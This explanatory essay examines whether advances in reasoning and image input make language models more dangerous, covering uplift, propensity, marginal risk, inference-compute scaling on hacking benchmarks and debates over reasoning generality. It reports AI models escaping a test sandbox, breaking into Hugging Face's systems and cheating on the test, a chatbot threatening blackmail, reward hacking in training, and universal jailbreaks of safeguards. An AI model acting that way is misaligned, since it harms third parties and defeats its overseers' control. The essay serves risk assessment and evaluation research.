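# Do Reasoning and Multimodal Abilities in Large Language Models Show a Growing Risk of Dangerous Capabilities?

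## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce text of its own, including answers, essays, translations and working software. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are built on such models. Since about 2023 these models have improved in two ways that bear on safety. They can work through a problem in many written steps before answering, and they can take in pictures and computer screens as well as text. Some researchers see these gains as a warning that models could soon help someone release a pathogen or break into a power grid, if they can't already. Others agree that the gains are real but doubt that they are strong evidence about the chance of a disaster.

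Both sides use words like "capability" and "risk" loosely, so people who seem to disagree about AI may be making different claims.

### Language models and the two improvements

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are units of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given a series of tokens, it computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Tokens are also the usual measure of how much work a model has done, and companies charge by the token. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra reads and $40 per million it writes, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

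A model is first trained and then used. During training, an algorithm runs the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, when it makes errors. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Shorter rounds of training then refine the model for particular kinds of work. During use, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model applies what it has learned to whatever a person types in. For most of the past decade, progress came mainly from bigger training runs. According to the same report, developers have more recently gained a good deal by letting models do more computing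 during use.

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. Developers train it to do this, largely on problems whose answers a computer can check. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube", then produced excuses for the clues that didn't fit. A reasoning model listed a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

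A multimodal model takes in images, sound, video or screens as well as text, and converts them into a form it can process alongside words. This matters in practice because a beginner in a laboratory may not know how to describe what has gone wrong in a dish of bacteria, but can photograph it.

Both improvements matter more when a model can act as an agent, meaning that extra software lets it work over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Reasoning helps an agent keep track of its plan, and multimodal abilities help because it often has to read screens designed for people.

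### From image input to agents, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4, which could accept images as well as text, and that September it made image input available to ChatGPT users. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December.

In 2025 reasoning models became the norm, and developers put much of their effort into agents, particularly for writing software and operating computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models, judged that better reasoning and better supporting software were likely reinforcing each other. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in mid-2025 models also beat human experts for the first time at troubleshooting laboratory work from photographs, a task that requires both reasoning and interpreting images.

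By 2026, models that combined reasoning with multimodal abilities were ordinary products. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person would, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Google followed on 13 October with Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented as a model for the hardest problems. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. These last two are among the strongest models open to the public at the end of 2026. TrustList's software directory entries, *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), list both as taking text and images, with reasoning that customers cannot switch off. Outsiders can therefore no longer test the same model with and without its reasoning, so it is getting harder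 to tell which improvement produced a new ability.

### Ability, dangerous capability, propensity and risk

A chemistry teacher who knows her subject well, explains it clearly and can plan an experiment could also make a poison if she chose to. Should her neighbours worry, even though she never will?

Her general **ability** is what she can do across all her work, and how well. Bengio and colleagues define a model's capabilities similarly, but add "in specific conditions". This qualifier matters because a model that fails at a task on its own may manage it with better tools or more time. Most published scores are meant to measure general ability.

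A **dangerous capability** is a specific ability that could materially help someone cause severe harm, or let a model cause it by itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, sets a stricter test, under which an ability becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software might meet that test, but solving an olympiad problem does not.

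Under the stricter test, a model's danger depends on who is using it. CSIS pictures each harmful outcome as a gate at some height, and each person or group as standing on a ladder with some of its rungs already in place. The rungs represent money, training, equipment, materials and accomplices, and a model may add more. Clear advice on growing a virus may do little for somebody with no laboratory, but it could be the last rung needed by a group that has one. The teacher would probably gain nothing from a model's explanation of the chemistry, because she already knows it.

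**Uplift** is that gain, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with the means they had before, usually the internet alone. Testing the model by itself can't measure it, because uplift depends on how people perform. In one study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan, compared with those who had only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that a little over half of the model group did. That is a large uplift in writing plans, but writing a workable plan is still well short of growing a virus.

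**Propensity** is what a person or a model tends to do, regardless of what they are able to do. The teacher's propensity is excellent, which is why her neighbours are safe. A model can also have a bad propensity but little capability. Bengio and colleagues recount how an early version of a well-known chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". The program had very little means of carrying out these threats. Conversely, a capable model that does exactly what a criminal asks can be dangerous without any bad tendency beyond obedience.

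The teacher's good character controls how her knowledge is used, but a model's abilities are available to anyone who can get it to answer, so the intentions that matter are mostly those of its users. Developers add filters and train models to refuse harmful requests. These measures change what a user receives but not what the model can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. When the first Fable came out in June, it automatically passed certain risky questions to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A tester who looked only at the public product's answers would badly underestimate the underlying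 model.

Safeguards are also imperfect. In every system it had tested up to its 2025 report, AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round refusals across many kinds of harmful request. The effort required did rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Testers still have good reason to ask what a model could do if it didn't refuse.

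A model's own tendencies do sometimes matter, especially when it acts as an agent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, they exploited a previously unknown flaw and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The episode required both great skill and a tendency to pursue a score in ways the testers had not intended, and either one alone would have been much less alarming.

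**Risk** is the last of the four notions and the one that matters most for policy. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. One simple way of combining them is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its size and add up the results. What people usually want to know about a model is its marginal risk, meaning the risk with the model in the world minus the risk there would have been without it. For any one kind of harm, that comes to

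marginal risk = (probability with the model − probability without it) × severity,

assuming that the model changes only how likely the harm is and not how bad it would be. Neither probability is a property of the model. Both depend on how many people want to do the harm, what else they need, who might stop them, and what the defenders can do with the same technology.

### The argument in four premises

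With these notions apart, the case for treating the two improvements as a warning looks like this:

1. The gains in reasoning and image input are real and general. They are not just better scores on familiar tests.
2. The gains carry over to tasks that matter for severe harm, such as troubleshooting work with viruses or finding flaws in software.
3. Models with these abilities help actual people, or agents acting alone, get further towards severe harm than they could before.
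4. That help makes serious harm appreciably more likely.

The conclusion is that progress in reasoning and image input is good evidence of a growing risk of severe harm. The first premise is about general ability, the second about dangerous capability, the third about uplift (or, for an agent, ability and propensity together), and the fourth about risk.

Each premise is a stronger claim than the one before it, so a reader can accept the earlier ones and reject a later one. For example, you might agree that models have become much better at mathematics but doubt that this does much for biology, where computers can check fewer answers. Even if you accept that models now outscore virologists on written questions, you might doubt that a beginner who reads the models' advice can grow anything. Some evidence supports this last doubt. Alongside AISI's result on written plans, CSIS cites a trial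 of 153 people doing hands-on laboratory work, in which access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multi-stage task. That finding concerns those models and participants, and models have improved a great deal since.

Each uncertain premise also lowers the chance that the whole argument holds. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the first premise a 95% chance of being true, the second 90% if the first holds, the third 60% if the first two hold, and the fourth 50% if the first three hold. Multiplying these gives about a 26% chance that all four are true, so this person thinks the argument is more likely to fail than to succeed, despite being confident in the early premises. Even so, a one-in-four chance that a technology is making mass-casualty attacks appreciably more likely would worry many people.

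The answer may also differ from one field to another. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, and developers can easily train models on code because they can test whether a program runs. Biology requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. CSIS argues on these grounds that cyber threats are arriving sooner than biological ones. A reader could consistently accept all four premises for cybersecurity but stop at the second or third for biology.

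If the argument failed, that would show only that improvements in reasoning and multimodal abilities are a poor guide to the danger, not that models are safe. Risk could still grow in other ways, for example through specialised programs that design proteins or genomes and have little to do with reasoning in words.

### Growing evidence and large risk

Evidence of a risk can grow without the risk being known to be large, but people easily confuse the two claims. Bengio and colleagues report that real-world evidence for several risks is growing, and they also write that "substantial uncertainty remains" about how far AI raises the overall level of biological and chemical risk.

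Suppose that without AI the chance of a man-made epidemic killing a million people were 1 in 10,000 each year, and that excellent new evidence showed models had doubled it to 1 in 5,000. Such an epidemic would still be very unlikely in any given year, but the expected toll would have risen from 100 deaths a year to 200. Whether to call that increase large depends on what it would cost to prevent. In reality nobody has firm figures for either chance, so even a convincing demonstration that models help people with one step towards causing an epidemic would not establish the overall risk.

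The same caution applies when developers say they cannot rule out a danger, as they began to do in 2025. Several released models with extra safeguards that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such a finding can reflect the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the model, and it doesn't show whether the danger is large or small. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

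## How extended reasoning works and what it adds

A reasoning model's performance depends partly on its training and partly on how long it is left to work. This matters for safety because users still control the working time after training ends and the model goes on sale. A tester on a small budget may stop a model after a few minutes, but a well-funded criminal group could leave the same model running for days.

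### From a prompt to a way of training

Extended reasoning began as a prompting technique. Around 2022, researchers noticed that language models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt included a phrase such as "let's think step by step". A model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token it writes, so writing out the steps lets it do more computing before it answers. It can also read intermediate results back from its own text. For example, a model that must give the product of 37 and 48 immediately has to do all the arithmetic within very few tokens. If it first writes that 37 × 50 is 1,850 and that 37 × 2 is 74, it only has to subtract to get 1,776.

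Prompting alone had limits. People publish finished solutions far more often than false starts, so a model that learns from published text sees few examples of somebody spotting a mistake and going back. With o1, OpenAI applied the step-by-step idea during training as well as during use, as ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests, pointed out at the time. OpenAI did this through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which a program rewards good results. According to *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), OpenAI was the first to use the method at scale, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5 brought it into the open in 2025. A typical recipe goes like this:

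1. A developer takes a model that has finished its main training and shows it worked solutions, so that it learns to set out its steps.
2. The model makes several attempts at each problem in a large collection.
3. A program checks the final answer of each attempt, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
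4. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Then the cycle repeats.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes training in which the model made 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt could run to 48,000 tokens, a limit the developers later raised to 64,000. They used a version of a common algorithm that compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. Suppose a right attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The algorithm uses these differences to strengthen the steps in the right attempts and weaken those in the wrong ones. (The usual version also divides the differences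 by the spread of the rewards.) If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from comparing them, so developers look for problems that the model solves some of the time.

Nobody has to specify how the model should reason. If attempts that recheck the arithmetic reach the right answer more often, rechecking becomes more common.

This kind of training depends on the check in step 3. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on people's opinions of which response is better. Developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those opinions, and its mistakes affect the training. In many reasoning tasks, a program can check the result instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as one reason why training with such checks became central to systems from o1 onwards. The developers of Mellum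 2 chose it for the same reason. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), each of their training problems had an "unambiguous, programmatic correctness check", so they didn't need a reward model whose noise might obscure the training signal.

Developers have since extended the method from single answers to agents. NVIDIA's training covered command-line work, office tasks, software engineering and web search as well as mathematics. Longer tasks make it harder to tell which actions contributed to the result. If an agent takes 200 actions to repair a server and gets one reward at the end, the algorithm gives useful and pointless commands the same credit. *Lean4AgenticRL* describes attempts to reward the intermediate steps too, but someone then has to judge those steps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that checking what an agent did is often a bigger obstacle than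 the agent's ability. The common failure is "reward hacking", in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the job. For example, a program that checks an agent's answers against an out-of-date copy of a web page will reward it for confidently reporting an outdated fact.

Hacking suits this way of training especially well because a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded, which is not possible for laboratory work. A developer can set up a computer with a known weakness and hide a secret string of characters on it, and the program then checks whether the agent has found the string.

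### What the first reasoning model could do

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 in 2024, reports that the model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and beat people with doctorates on a set of physics, biology and chemistry questions. Its performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking.

Before o1's full release in December 2024, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested whether these gains carried over to hazardous work. They compared o1 with four earlier models (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The strongest of those was usually Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not use extended reasoning. In the cybersecurity tests, the institutes counted a task as solved if a model completed it at least once in ten tries.

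| Test | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 40 tasks from hacking competitions | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (0% = starting program, 100% = best human result) | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering tasks, single try | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning tasks, single try | 57% | 58% |

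(The joint report's summary gives o1 46% on the apprentice tasks, but its detailed results give 36%.)

The o1 model scored higher than the other models only on Cybench, and with 40 tasks the margins of error overlap. Still, it solved every task that any other model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. That is the most mathematical category, where you would expect this kind of training to help.

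In biology, only the American institute published results. It tested o1 on five categories of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. The model scored below human experts on four categories and about level with them on the fifth, reading tables. When the testers took its most frequent answer over 20 tries, it reached the experts' level on one difficult category, planning how to assemble pieces of DNA, though on only 33 questions.

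These results suggest that a jump in reasoning scores does not mean a jump in every dangerous capability. But they probably understate what o1 could do. The institutes received a version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and they had little time to work around this. On one set of tasks involving faulty tools, it scored 24%, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The testers also stopped each Cybench attempt after 100 messages and spent much less on each task than a human professional would have cost. As the number of messages grew, o1 kept solving more tasks, while the other models levelled off more noticeably.

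### One long attempt or many short ones

A user can put extra computing power into one long attempt, which researchers call serial scaling, or divide it among many separate attempts, which they call parallel scaling.

In a long attempt, a model can build on what it has found. An agent trying to get into a server can list the programs running there, test one for a flaw, read the error message and change its plan. But an agent that makes a mistake early may never recover, and a model can only read a limited amount of text at once. Testers now work around that limit with "compaction", in which the model replaces the older part of its record of the attempt with a summary and then continues.

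Separate attempts start afresh each time, so an early mistake spoils only one of them. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt looks almost useless in a single trial, but over 50 attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Repeated attempts needn't be expensive. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models unusually large budgets for hacking tasks, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of AISI's own runs at about $10. At that price and a 2% success rate, each success would cost $500 on average.

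The formula holds only if attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose a model averages 2% over a set of tasks because it has a 4% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. Fifty attempts per task would then solve about 87% of the feasible half and none of the others, or 44% overall instead of the 64% the formula gives. No number of attempts would get past 50%. The effect was large for o1 on Cybench, where the model succeeded in 34.5% of single attempts. If every attempt at every task had independently had that same chance, ten attempts per task would have solved more than 98% of the tasks. They actually solved 45%, because o1 solved about a dozen tasks every time and never solved 22 of them.

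To benefit from repeated attempts, a user also needs an easy way to recognise success. The American and British institutes counted the best of ten tries only on tasks where a user could easily tell whether the model had succeeded. A user can see whether an exploit has opened a locked file, but finding the one working plan among 50 different laboratory plans could take months of lab work. A user could instead pick the most common answer, as the testers did with o1 on the DNA questions, but a correct answer that turns up once in 50 tries will rarely be the most common.

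Even in hacking, an agent can't always retry without consequence, as it can on a practice machine. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed.

### What larger budgets reveal

Most published test scores come from a single compute budget, often a modest one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much testing at those budgets misses. The researchers, most of them at AISI, tested six models on five benchmarks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They then added AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

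Each model worked in a simple loop, with compaction to let it continue past its context limit. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if it kept repeating itself. On the five main benchmarks, every model made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one, the model learned only that its answer had been received. In the other, called "oracle" feedback, it learned whether the answer was right or, on the medical test, how many points it had earned. The cybersecurity results came only from tests in which the model learned when it had succeeded.

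| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Effect of going beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
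| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |
| AISI hacking tasks | 71 | 2.5–50 million | 50 million | All 10 models still improving at the limit |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | 10–100 million | 100 million | 3 of 5 models still improving at the limit |

The gains are averages over models and both feedback conditions, and they varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure is especially unreliable because there were only twelve problems, so each one changes a score by about eight points, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

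AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026 to accompany the study, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. The two software benchmarks appear to show no gain, but their usual token budgets were already large.

On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the tiny usual token budget, and hundreds of times more tokens made almost no difference. Perhaps further reasoning can't supply medical facts the models don't know. McFadyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the grading may have been at fault, because an older and weaker model graded the answers, or that their basic loop may not have suited the task.

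Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools. When they could keep submitting answers and were told whether each was right, their success rate rose by 25 points between the first answer and the last, compared with 9 points when they weren't told. Feedback made no statistically clear difference on FrontierMath and TerminalBench. This may be because the models could run code on those tests, so they could already check their answers.

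The researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last answer in a further analysis of attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was steepest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models could test their code, they kept the correct answers they found. For the other benchmarks, the headline scores therefore partly reflect what a user could get with a reliable way to pick out the right answer.

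Splitting the same total budget among ten attempts helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance that at least one attempt succeeded was 61%, compared with 42% for a single long attempt. The chance rose only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Hard mathematics and software problems seem to need a lot of uninterrupted work before a fresh start helps. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, the three newest did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, which suggests that they had become better at recovering from their own mistakes.

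### How the budget changes estimates of hacking ability

The token budget makes a particularly large difference in cybersecurity. In the March tests, recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Models solved around 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't do any of them.

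A low token limit reduces performance most on the hardest tasks. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the number of tokens agents needed with the time a skilled person would take. Token use rose roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that would take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The scatter was wide, but the pattern implies that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter for severe harm. For example, The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

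Researchers often summarize an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI used a demanding success rate of 80%. On hacking tasks, the best models in its analysis had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The models were the same in both cases, so the lower figure alone would have greatly understated what they could already do.

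Progress also looked faster with the larger budget, because newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, the trend in the best horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If growth is exponential, a horizon that doubled every eight months at the smaller budget would double every five months at the larger one.

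McFadyen and colleagues looked at where that advantage comes from. On all six benchmarks with enough tasks to compare, newer models solved problems that older ones couldn't. They solved problems more consistently on five of the six, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. So recent progress has come more from solving harder problems than from solving the same problems with fewer tokens. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

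All these horizon estimates come from isolated practice tasks and from models more than six months old. The strongest current models have since broken into a much better defended simulated network, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes.

### When a score is only a lower bound

If a model's results are still improving when the tester stops, its score is a lower bound on what it can do. This matters when a developer has promised stronger safeguards for models above a certain level of ability. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Testing with only the smaller budget could place the model below a threshold that it might cross with the larger one.

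A model's best performance is often more informative about danger than its average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that testers should look for what an agent can achieve with ample resources, and even let a person step in when it gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA. Abilities that appear only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread. The paper warns that scores can also overstate ability, because models train on tasks that closely resemble the tests, so a high score doesn't show how general an ability is.

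A larger budget helps most where a model can check its own work. *AutoDataBench* (2026), for example, tests whether agents can write good practice tasks for other models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 out of 1 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. The extra time mainly helped it set the difficulty of the tasks better. An agent can't work out by thought alone how hard another model will find a task. It has to run that model, see how often the model succeeds and adjust the task, and 45 minutes did not leave enough time for that.

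Some agents use this kind of loop better than others. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of electronic circuit design, OpenAI's models made more tool calls as the circuits grew, and their scores fell less than those of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the open-weight models had already used much of their time on small circuits. This is only a correlation, and the stronger models may be better at designing circuits, but it fits the pattern McFadyen and colleagues found across generations.

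Extra computing at the time of use can't always bring a weaker model up to the level of a stronger one, however. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared published scores from models of many sizes and found diminishing returns in every period examined, with performance eventually levelling off. Models with more training did better with the same amount of computing at the time of use. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many as the 111,000 that models with ten times as much training needed for the same performance. The comparison is rough because the models differed in other ways too, and it covers mostly question-and-answer tests, where working longer helps less than it does in hacking.

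The amount of computing a model needs during use also affects who can misuse it. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if the best results require a lot of computing, open-weight models become somewhat less important, because having a copy of the model is no longer enough. A lone criminal could download one but might not be able to afford the computing needed to get its best results. That protection may not last long. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad collection of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year, although the rate varies widely with the score chosen. If the same rate applied to a hacking task that costs $10,000 today, it would cost about $140 in a year.

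## Whether the gains reflect general ability

The case for treating reasoning gains as a warning begins with the premise that they are real and general. Three rival explanations could account for some or all of the rise in scores:

- Models have memorised the tests. If so, scores should fall on problems that nobody has published.
- Training only brings out what the base model, meaning the model before its reasoning training, could already do. If so, the base model should catch up when it gets enough attempts.
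- The skill breaks down outside familiar problems. If so, accuracy should fall sharply when someone makes a problem longer or changes its rules.

More than one of these could be true at once, and each could be true of some problems and not others.

### Memorised tests

The text that models learn from can include test questions along with their answers. The American mathematics competition AIME offers a rough check for this because it has new problems every year. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that models did worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, although human contestants did better in 2025. They suspected that the older problems had leaked into the training data.

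Leaked problems probably inflate scores, but they don't explain most of the gain from reasoning. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested three small open-weight models on the 2024 and 2025 problems. When a model stopped reasoning too soon, they inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue. Without reasoning, the strongest model, Qwen3-8B, solved 23% of the 2024 problems and 20% of the 2025 ones. With 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 73% and 53%. The 20-point difference between the years may well reflect memorisation, though with 30 problems a year it amounts to only six problems. But reasoning still more than doubled the score on the 2025 problems, even though the model had memorised the same material with and without it.

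In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) used only unpublished problems. Experts wrote 820 of them, spending about 11 hours of work on each, and the researchers kept them all private until they had tested 22 models. One problem changes the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river by adding weights for the passenger and the raft, plus a dove that provides some lift, so the textbook solution no longer works. In another, the model must identify the building that hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States introduced only in 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

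Reasoning helped on these problems too. The researchers rated each model's ability on a scale that accounts for problem difficulty. Switching on reasoning raised Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B by about one unit, on a leaderboard that spans about three. No model can have memorised the answers to these problems, so memorisation can't be the main explanation of the gain.

### Ability the base model already had

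Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning training may add little that is new. According to Shojaee and colleagues, Yue's team found that ordinary models caught up with their reasoning versions when both had many attempts and needed only one success. If so, the training makes good answers more frequent but doesn't make new ones possible.

Apple's researchers confirmed this for MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems. With the same number of tokens, the ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek did about as well as the reasoning versions. But the reasoning versions did better on AIME 2024, and their lead was larger on AIME 2025. They also stayed ahead on logic puzzles of medium difficulty, however many tokens the ordinary versions got. So the explanation seems right for easier problems but doubtful for harder ones.

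Training can make a model more dangerous even where it only brings out abilities the base model already had. Suppose a base model gives a correct plan once in 1,000 attempts and training raises that to one in two. The base model may already have had the ability, but someone who can't recognise a correct plan could use only the trained model. And if an open-weight model has dangerous abilities that it rarely shows, anyone with the skill and computing power can try to bring them out with further training.

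### Apple's puzzle experiments

*The Illusion of Thinking* became famous for its evidence that reasoning breaks down. The researchers chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver uses a spare peg to move a stack of disks from one peg to another. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers, restacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river. The models attempted each puzzle 25 times at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

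On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored about zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models collapsed at around eight disks. Near the point of collapse, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

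Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few such river puzzles in training because they are rarer on the web. This contrast is their best evidence that the model's skill at these puzzles depends on familiarity.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that some of the river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross safely in a boat with three seats. He also argued that models were cutting long answers short rather than failing to reason. One model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models nearly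 always succeeded with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, though he ran only a few trials.

Apple's researchers then dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, but stood by their conclusion. In the river puzzle, models mostly failed with only three pairs. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, they typically went wrong around move 40, long before they reached their output limit. A model may be able to write a program for the Tower of Hanoi from memory, because the standard solution probably appears in its training data.

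Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' claims on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, to rule out answer length as the problem, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On river puzzles that had solutions, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences of crossings work. So Lawsen was right about the large river puzzles, but output limits don't fully explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

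### Small slips in long tasks

A model could also know exactly what to do and still slip while doing it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for how quickly slips add up. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, the longest task it completes with probability *s* has about

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps.

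A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

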